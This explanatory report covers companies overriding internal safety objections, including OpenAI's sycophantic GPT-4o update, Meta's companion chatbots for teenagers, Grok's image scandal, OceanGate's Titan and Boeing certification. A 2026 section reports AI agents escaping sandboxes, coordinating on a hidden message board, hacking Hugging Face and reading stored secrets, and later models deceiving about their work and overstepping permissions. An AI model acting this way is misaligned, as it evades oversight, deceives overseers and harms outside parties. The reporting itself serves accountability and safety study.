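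In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would stop assessing models for persuasion before release (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A disagreement like the one over GPT-4o's rating could therefore no longer block a launch under the updated framework.

### The update that flattered its users

Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the behaviour arose and how the reviewers' concerns failed to stop the release.

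OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI thinks that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the part of the score that had limited flattery.

The updated model did well on OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Users who had the new version were also more likely to come back daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By then the return rate was an important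 measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

Before a launch, experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics than to the testers' vague concern, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

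The concern may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. The company says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion was never included in the formal test results. In that case, the team had identified the problem, but the release process gave it no good way to tell the people deciding on the release.

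Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The A/B test was a particularly poor way to settle the question because OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval, then took their approval as evidence that the training had gone well. A model could pass that test by flattering people. The expert testers were a more independent check, since their job was to compare the model with OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

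OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Users soon complained. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Withdrawing the update did not end the sycophancy, because the previous version was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, so these cases do not measure the harm it did.

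OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, the company published a longer account that described the decision to launch and promised changes to the rules. Problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty can now block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, announce even small updates and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It did not say who would make the final decision when testers' judgements conflict with the metrics.

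OpenAI released its next main model, GPT-5, in August 2025. It flattered users less, and outside experts found it safer. But commercial pressure remained, and in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### How the objections lost

The Bard reviewers had the strongest case of the three groups, with a written evaluation and a clear recommendation. Google's published replies argue that a limited launch with disclaimers made the faults in Bard's answers acceptable, and they cite no tests that proved the reviewers wrong about those answers. GPT-4o's testers had a weaker case because they were asking for more time and could not show in advance what it would reveal. The testers in 2025 had a correct hunch, but results from a test that rewarded the fault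 contradicted it.

The objectors also had to persuade people with reasons to launch. Gennai sent her analysis to executives, including the heads of the business, and Murati was working to a date chosen to upstage Google. In its account of the 2025 decision, OpenAI says only that "we" made it. Each dispute left some trace at the time, in an edited evaluation, an agreed fallback plan or a Slack channel. But none of the published accounts describes a signed decision that stated the objection and answered it.

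The New York Times reported that in March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later. OpenAI's 2025 update is decent evidence for that view, since the company withdrew it within days. But OpenAI learned of the fault quickly largely because it annoyed people enough to complain. Users would be much slower to report a chatbot they enjoyed depending on, and someone using one to build a weapon would not report it at all.

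## Meta, xAI and OceanGate, where no one inside could overrule the leader

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, although the dismissal lasted less than five days. At Meta, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, the leader himself controlled the company. Staff he overruled had nobody higher to appeal to.

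### Meta's chatbots and teenagers

In August 2025 Reuters disclosed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters investigation. The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

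Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after the reporters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. US Senator Edward Markey wrote to the company that it had disregarded the warning he gave two years earlier about chatbots and young people.

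Several departments reviewed and approved the rulebook, which makes it different from an informal override. Their staff either accepted the passages about children or missed them among the 200 pages, so a signature on the whole document was poor evidence that anyone had thought about a particular rule.

Documents from a lawsuit show more clearly what safety staff wanted and what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta for failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026 the court made public a filing that quoted employees' emails and messages about AI companions, chatbots that Meta designed for friendship or romance. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described the filing.

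In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic companions who were under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them on this point. In a February message, an employee relayed his view that adults should not have romances with under-18 characters, and that companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

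According to the summary of a 20 February meeting, Zuckerberg thought Meta should otherwise be "less restrictive than proposed" and should present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship". In March an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could turn the chatbots off, but the leaders of the AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision". Staff were meanwhile working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

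New Mexico alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone accuses the state of "cherry-picking documents" and says that even these documents show Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit companions. Stone is right about the February message, but his published reply doesn't address parental controls. The evidence on those is second-hand because the filing contains no message that Zuckerberg wrote himself.

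"Mark decision" also shows how hard it can be for staff to check whether an order really came from the leader. Zuckerberg may have considered parental controls and rejected them, or the AI group's leaders may have exaggerated something he said. Mira Murati could check Altman's claim about GPT-4 Turbo with OpenAI's general counsel, but a Meta employee who doubted the AI group's leaders would have had to ask Zuckerberg.

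In January 2026, nearly two years after the argument over parental controls, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

### What voting control does to board review

Meta's directors could in principle have examined that argument. But Zuckerberg, who also chairs the board, has a majority of the shareholder votes because his shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. This arrangement lets a founder control a company while owning a small part of it. For example, a founder with 15 of a company's 100 shares would have 150 votes, and all the other shareholders would have 85.

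Shareholders elect the directors, so Zuckerberg can choose who sits on the board and replace anyone who opposes him. The directors can still ask for documents, as Helen Toner did at OpenAI, or question staff, or resign and explain why. Any of these might change his mind, but the directors can overrule him only for as long as he lets them stay, so their review is close to advice.

Founder control protects careful and reckless decisions equally well, because shareholders cannot dismiss the founder. This gives a reasonable argument for it, since a founder can delay a product that an ordinary chief executive would feel forced to launch for shareholders who want quick profits. Zuckerberg could have held back the companions until they had parental controls without fearing for his job. But when a founder makes a reckless decision, outsiders have to correct the mistakes.

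In New Mexico, a jury awarded $375 million after finding that Meta hid the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). In August 2026 the judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large, and ordered it to pay another $567 million towards state programmes (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). In October the state won a $25 billion penalty in a separate case about Facebook users' privacy (PBS News, 2026, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*).

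All of Meta's shareholders bear these penalties, which do not reduce Zuckerberg's voting power. In the August ruling, the judge also compared Meta's platforms to factories and ordered the company to protect children better, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Zuckerberg cannot replace the judge for demanding safeguards, as he could a director.

### Grok's standing instructions

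xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that is built into Musk's social network, X. Like other chatbots, Grok receives a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the company places before each conversation. A few words there can change Grok's answers to everyone without any new training, so an employee who can edit the prompt can make a large change very quickly.

In February 2025 Grok briefly had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to IT-Online, xAI called this an "unauthorised modification" that broke its policies and acknowledged that someone had circumvented its review process. xAI did not name the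 person.

The company then promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

Publishing the prompts is the strongest of these measures because outsiders can spot a suspicious change whoever made it. They have to trust that xAI publishes the version it uses, and they cannot learn from a prompt how the company trained the model. The review rule is useful against a rogue engineer, but it restricts employees. xAI has not implicated Musk in either change, but it did not explain in its announcement what a reviewer should do if the owner requests a change. If the reviewer refused, Musk could find another.

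### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025 many X users discovered they could tag Grok under a photograph and ask it to undress the person in it. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the five other leading websites for such material averaged 79, according to Fortune (2026).

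AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images from the week to 1 January. Of the images that showed people, 53% had someone in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing, and 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Gold reported these figures for CNN in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. xAI already had a written policy against pornographic likenesses of people and the sexualisation of children.

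Gold's sources said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok. One described a meeting in the weeks before the scandal at which Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. Around then, Vincent Stark, xAI's head of product safety, and two other members of its small safety team, Norman Mu and Alex Chen, announced that they were leaving. The report does not establish why. A second source said staff had repeatedly raised concerns with Musk and others about inappropriate content.

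A Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, reported that xAI similarly embraced sexual material as part of a push for popularity and ignored internal warnings. In the spring of 2025 the company asked employees who worked on training data to sign a waiver agreeing to work with such content. According to heise online's *Media report*, which summarised the investigation, safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, and xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

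Most of these sources are anonymous, and none of the accounts describes Musk reading and rejecting a safety finding about the image generator. xAI may hardly have had a release gate for him to override. The Decoder summarised another outlet's interview with a former employee, who said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." Musk attributed departures from xAI to a restructuring.

Musk's argument that chatbots often refuse harmless requests is a serious one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that a company can check whether images contain children and make its model more cautious, but that this slows the model down, uses more computing power and blocks some innocent requests. Those drawbacks are a reason to tune the filters carefully, but a weak reason to let strangers make undressed images of people without their consent.

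xAI answered CNN's questions with an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies". In public, X said it removed illegal content, suspended accounts and worked with the police, and Musk said that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This puts the responsibility on users, although xAI had built the tool and could change what it would draw.

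Governments acted within days. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, said it had made "urgent contact" with Musk's companies. India's technology ministry ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance, Malaysia opened an investigation, and a spokesman for the European Commission called the childlike images "illegal" and "appalling". Later in January, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including paying ones. X also blocked Grok from creating such images where they are illegal. PBS News reported that the separate Grok Imagine app still produced explicit images, and that governments including Malaysia's and Indonesia's continued to act. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over images of herself.

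In April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that the people building advanced AI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. By then SpaceX, his rocket company, had bought xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

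### OceanGate's *Titan*

The fullest record of a leader overruling his own staff comes from OceanGate, whose submersible *Titan* imploded on 18 June 2023. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) explains how the implosion came about, drawing on sworn testimony, company emails, sensor data and a recording the chief executive made himself.

Stockton Rush was OceanGate's co-founder, chief executive, chief pilot, main investor and secretary of its board. The company's safety manual called for a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who held the post, and several employees regarded Rush as the safety officer by default. He could therefore set the limits for a dive, decide whether *Titan* met them, and pilot the submersible himself.

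The board had little effect on Rush. One director, a retired Coast Guard admiral, said meetings were mostly Rush explaining his plans, and he could not recall a director objecting to any of them. OceanGate had advertised the admiral's oversight of regulatory matters, although the admiral had told Rush he had no expertise in them. He still called Rush "a hero" when investigators interviewed him.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations at the time, according to The Jerusalem Post, inspected *Titan* before its first trials. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report on 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and said nobody should use the vessel in trials until OceanGate dealt with them. The next day he argued for more tests of the hull in a two-hour meeting that Rush recorded. Rush said he had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that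 it was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later and never formally answered his report.

Another manager did stop Rush for a while. In the spring of 2019 the director of engineering refused to approve dives to the *Titanic* because the hull was flexing too much and its sensors were giving warnings. Rush agreed to more test dives. In May a pilot found a crack about four feet long in the hull, and OceanGate eventually scrapped that hull and built another.

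Rush fired the director of engineering soon afterwards. According to the director, Rush said that two board members thought the company should have known about the hull and that someone had to take the blame. If so, the board members' concern about the hull led to the firing of the man who had refused to approve it.

The second hull also showed a warning sign, on 15 July 2022. As *Titan* was surfacing from its 80th dive, the people inside and in a boat nearby heard a loud bang. At the same moment, strain gauges, which measured how much the hull deformed, registered a sudden shift. A new director of engineering noticed the shift in a few sensors and told Rush, who decided that *Titan* had probably moved in its frame and ordered no further investigation. Neither of them had the expertise in carbon fibre to interpret the readings.

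The strain on a sound hull should rise steadily with depth, because water pressure does. On a graph of strain against depth, the dives before the bang gave a straight line. On the three dives after it, the line bent in shallow water, which strongly suggests that layers of the carbon fibre had separated. OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which hid the change. Investigators saw it at once when they plotted the same data against depth. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also criticises OceanGate's analysis of these data.

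OceanGate left *Titan* outdoors through much of the Canadian winter, although a dockyard had offered to cover it for $1,750. The director of engineering left in early 2023 because, he testified, "the safety was being compromised way too much". Rush did not replace him before that summer's dives. The Coast Guard concluded that Rush wanted nobody in a position to block them, though the company was also so short of money that it had asked employees to go without pay for a time. On *Titan*'s next dive to the depth of the wreck, the hull imploded at about 3,350 metres. Rush and his four passengers died instantly.

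Rush's death is evidence that leaders can take excessive risks even when they share the consequences. He piloted *Titan* and had lent OceanGate $1.85 million in its last year. He had strong reasons to estimate the risk correctly, but he had removed or ignored the people who could have corrected his estimate.

### Pressure from outside the company

Staff who cannot overrule a leader can still leave. In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together, which helped bring Altman back. A few safety specialists who leave one at a time have much less power, and their departure can make the next override easier. OceanGate replaced experienced staff with contractors and volunteers, who were less able to challenge Rush.

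Customers did little to restrain the leaders either. Many of Grok's users wanted the images, and the women in them were often not involved in requesting them. OceanGate's passengers were risking their own lives, and the company's waiver told them that *Titan* was experimental and uncertified. It also said that *Titan* had made "fewer than 90 dives", a total that included 49 by the scrapped hull. Passengers on the final voyage signed the waiver on the ship, long after they could have cancelled without losing their $250,000. OceanGate had already spent customers' payments on running costs, so it could not easily refund them. Customers still waiting for a dive gave Rush another reason to keep diving.

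The press and the courts had more success against Meta. Reporters needed only a few questions to get the company to delete rules that let its AI companions flirt with children, and the lawsuit made public messages that staff could not safely have published themselves. By the time either happened, teenagers had been using the companions for more than a year.

Regulators can act sooner if they know about the danger and have some power over the company. Countries that objected to Grok had some power over X because it needed to keep operating there. In the OceanGate case, Lochridge complained to the American workplace safety agency in February 2018, more than five years before the implosion. The agency had a backlog and never began its investigation, and the email meant to alert the Coast Guard did not reach the intended officer. OceanGate sued Lochridge, who withdrew his complaint that December.

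An independent inspector might have stopped Rush without anyone having to complain. Shipowners commonly hire a *classification society*, which checks a vessel's design and construction against published standards. Its engineers do not report to the owner and can withhold certification. The American Bureau of Shipping had classed OceanGate's first submersible, *Antipodes*. But Rush came to believe that these societies held back innovation, and he never had *Titan* classed, even after more than 20 submersible experts signed a letter in 2018 urging him to follow the industry's standards.

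American law required an inspection certificate for a submersible that carried paying passengers. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists" and took them to a wreck in international waters. After the implosion, the Coast Guard concluded that the customers had been passengers, but nobody had enforced the rule during *Titan*'s three seasons of dives to the *Titanic*.

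## Security warnings set aside and a model withheld at OpenAI in 2026

Within a few months of 2026, OpenAI's leaders responded to internal warnings in opposite ways. Executives told two employees who were worried about monitoring that tests had to move quickly so the company could release its models on time. Later, after models under test had broken out and attacked another company, OpenAI gave up a planned release because the new model had behaved badly in tests.

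### The employees' warning

Months before the attack, the two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing their abilities. The executives answered that the tests needed to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the releases on schedule, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried a New York Times investigation. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

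The reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees gave a warning. The investigation does not name the executives or establish whether either employee had a formal role in reviewing models. According to an automatically generated summary of the article by The New York Times, OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems. That is too general to show whether the company disputes the exchange.

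The executives may have had a legitimate reason to hurry, because these tests show whether a model is dangerous and slower tests delay that knowledge. But the employees' complaint was about monitoring, and OpenAI could have monitored the tests without abandoning them, though it would have needed more computing power and perhaps a later release date.

It is also unclear whether the executives broke a rule. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise a model's risks during development, whatever its release plans, if the model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the higher of the framework's two risk levels. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as only "High" for cybersecurity. The executives overrode an objection, but there may have been no required check at that stage for them to bypass.

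### From the first signs to the attack

The models that later broke out were working as *agents*, which are running copies of a model that use software tools to carry out a task. OpenAI had meant many of them to work separately and without internet access. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

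- 12 May: During a training run, an agent left a message for other agents on a shared internal service. The service gradually became an unauthorised message board.
- 26 May: An agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May.
- 27 June: A security tool alerted staff to suspicious behaviour. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test.
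- 4 July: The agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day.
- 8 July: OpenAI had rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. Tests resumed, and agents got back onto the internet and set up a new board the same day.
- 10 to 12 July: Agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
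- 19 July: Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. It connected its models to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly found that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. They fixed a damaged service and let the tests resume, but the more serious problem was that the agents were working together.

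This was mostly a failure to pass on information, unlike the executives' answer to the two employees. The staff on call in June could apparently have stopped the test, but OpenAI has published nothing indicating that they knew what the other team had seen in May. Someone who knew that might have judged the alert differently.

OpenAI accepts some of this criticism, though its wording varies. According to Axios, the technical report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's own summary of the report, published the same day, said that they "should have" done so.

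The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, Axios reported. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as login credentials. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data, but it acknowledged that the agents also used accounts on four other services during the attack (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face learned who was responsible only about ten days after the intrusion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

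### Would better monitoring have helped?

OpenAI's own investigation largely supports the two employees. The company already had automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. It also switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full hacking ability.

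OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate probably somewhat overstates what the employees' request would have achieved. After the attack, the company used its findings from the investigation to make the monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved, so the monitors available in the spring might have missed more. Staff could also have dismissed an alert, as they did in June.

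Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was more critical, telling Fortune (2026) that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads". The dispute is therefore about how OpenAI decided which work was risky, and the employees had made a similar complaint.

The role of the release date is harder to establish. An internal research model drove most of the attack. OpenAI had never planned to release that model, so a launch date for it cannot have been the reason for testing it without monitors. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's newest public model, also took part, and rushing one set of models can affect how a company tests others. But the published accounts do not connect the executives' answer to the tests that went wrong.

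### The pauses in training

OpenAI shut down the research model and encrypted it. It stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually let the work resume. It also hired outside advisers, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

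OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, partly because of the attack and partly because of Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking abilities. It would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack.

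This slowdown is the clearest case in 2026 of a written rule restraining OpenAI. The company had set the "Critical" threshold in advance, and when Astra approached it, the rule restricted internal work as well as the launch. OpenAI still had to judge whether a model was close enough to the threshold for the rule to apply. After the Hugging Face attack, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if such an attack "doesn't cross the line into Critical", OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The same article said the threshold might require an even more serious kind of security flaw. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had placed at that level, so it had not placed the research model there.

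It is less clear which rule, if any, required the two-week training pause. OpenAI attributed its slower pace to the attack and Astra's abilities, and said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. Shepparton News reported that the company did not answer questions about when the pause began. If it began before 7 August, OpenAI had not yet announced that Astra might be "Critical", and the pause would look more like a decision its leaders made in response to the attack.

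OpenAI has not named the person who ordered the pause. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the attack and received regular briefings on the new controls and their impact. Those briefings would have given the directors a chance to object, but OpenAI does not say that they approved the pause, asked for it or changed its terms.

The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the "Critical" threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. One new test used the hardest tasks from the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face attack. It gave models a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests simulating the original conditions, while Astra never tried. OpenAI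 launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

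The model had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In Jain's account, summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, the model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and it went beyond its assigned tasks, using outside tools and services without asking permission.

According to Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), Jain also said the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that does not give up easily, but persistence had also contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Of the test tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An agent that gave up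 on such tasks would have had less reason to look for answers in another company's systems.

Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Ray and Gangwar described it as a cancellation. Gangwar noted that OpenAI could still launch the model later, although the Journal's report suggested that the company would concentrate on making future models safer.

None of these reports identifies who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but that does not establish that she had the authority to stop a release. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns, which may mean that their advice persuaded an executive. The reports do not mention any role for Altman or the Safety and Security Committee. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and gave OpenAI credit for it, but argued that a private company should not be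 the one to decide.

It is also unclear which rule set the "bar" that Jain meant, because at least three could have applied. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said that problems with a model's honesty could block a release. *Path to Astra* requires a very high standard of alignment for models with "Critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model must go through before staff use it internally. OpenAI has not tied the decision to any of these rules or published the score that GPT-6.1 needed.

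Without that score, outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed a fixed requirement or whether leaders decided to wait after seeing disappointing results. Either would be a reasonable ground for withholding a model, but of the two, only a fixed requirement would also restrain a chief executive who wanted to release the next one.

### What changed between the spring and September

The best-supported explanation is that the attack made the risk something OpenAI could measure. In the spring, the two employees warned that monitoring might miss a problem. By September, the company had seen its models deceive and overstep, and it had built tests for that behaviour. GPT-6.1's critics could therefore cite test results, which the testers who wanted more time for GPT-4o in 2024 did not have.

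OpenAI had also made its rules stricter, and now required monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models used tools. It promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it, which nobody seems to have settled properly before the July restart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes alignment tests when the company begins using a model internally. These rules came out of the attack, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the attack.

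Public attention had also grown. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, former researchers had issued widely shared warnings, employees had resigned, and Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1. The upcoming meeting could have made restraint more attractive, but the company also had to respond that day to the Journal's report.

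Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A new model could impress investors, but a second attack shortly before the sale could frighten them. No published document shows which consideration weighed more with OpenAI, or whether anyone raised either when discussing GPT-6.1.

Withholding GPT-6.1 may also have hurt OpenAI less than delaying the earlier models would have. OpenAI already had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reported that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that is already turning customers away loses less by postponing another model. The cancellation is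 therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act if it had nothing else to launch and a rival were ahead.

Staff changes are the hardest explanation to assess. After the attack, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks from AI, and gave its duties to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* links the move to concerns about weaker oversight as OpenAI prepared for the share sale and lost senior staff. The entry, which was generated automatically for a database of AI incidents, includes no explanation from OpenAI.

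Spreading the team's work among other groups could help if it brought safety staff closer to the people training the models, since the May sighting did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. But it could also leave nobody whose main job is to notice such risks and keep raising them. Dissolving the team did not by itself remove the release gate, because the Safety Advisory Group is separate from it.

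The cancellation of GPT-6.1 shows that OpenAI could still withhold a model, but not that the reorganisation helped. It is unclear from the published accounts whether former members of the team worked on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, or whether the executives who had turned down the two employees took part in the later decision. If those executives did take part, they changed their minds after an attack. Otherwise, OpenAI may have made a better decision in September partly because different people were responsible for it.

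## Boeing and the employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

AI companies mostly write their own release gates, whereas the law imposes gates on American aircraft makers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify each new design, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate. But the FAA authorises Boeing's employees to do much of the checking. They can approve parts of a design, and individual aircraft, on the agency's behalf, while Boeing continues to pay, supervise and promote them.

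This *delegated certification* is separation of duties inside one company. A manager who wants to deliver an aircraft needs a colleague's signature, and the colleague's power to withhold it is a form of stop authority. Whether the colleague uses that power depends partly on how safe they feel refusing their employer.

### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing's staff

Aviation regulators around the world delegate some of their work because they have limited staff and a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. The FAA has done so for more than 50 years. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so delegation can coexist with an excellent safety record.

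*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains how the arrangement changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as certifiers, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a system the FAA created in 2005, Boeing appoints and manages the certifiers itself. An FAA office with about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, oversaw about 1,500 Boeing certifiers. Boeing managers and advisers stood between the certifiers and the FAA, partly to spare the agency's experts from too many enquiries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that certifiers once knew they would "lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer exists.

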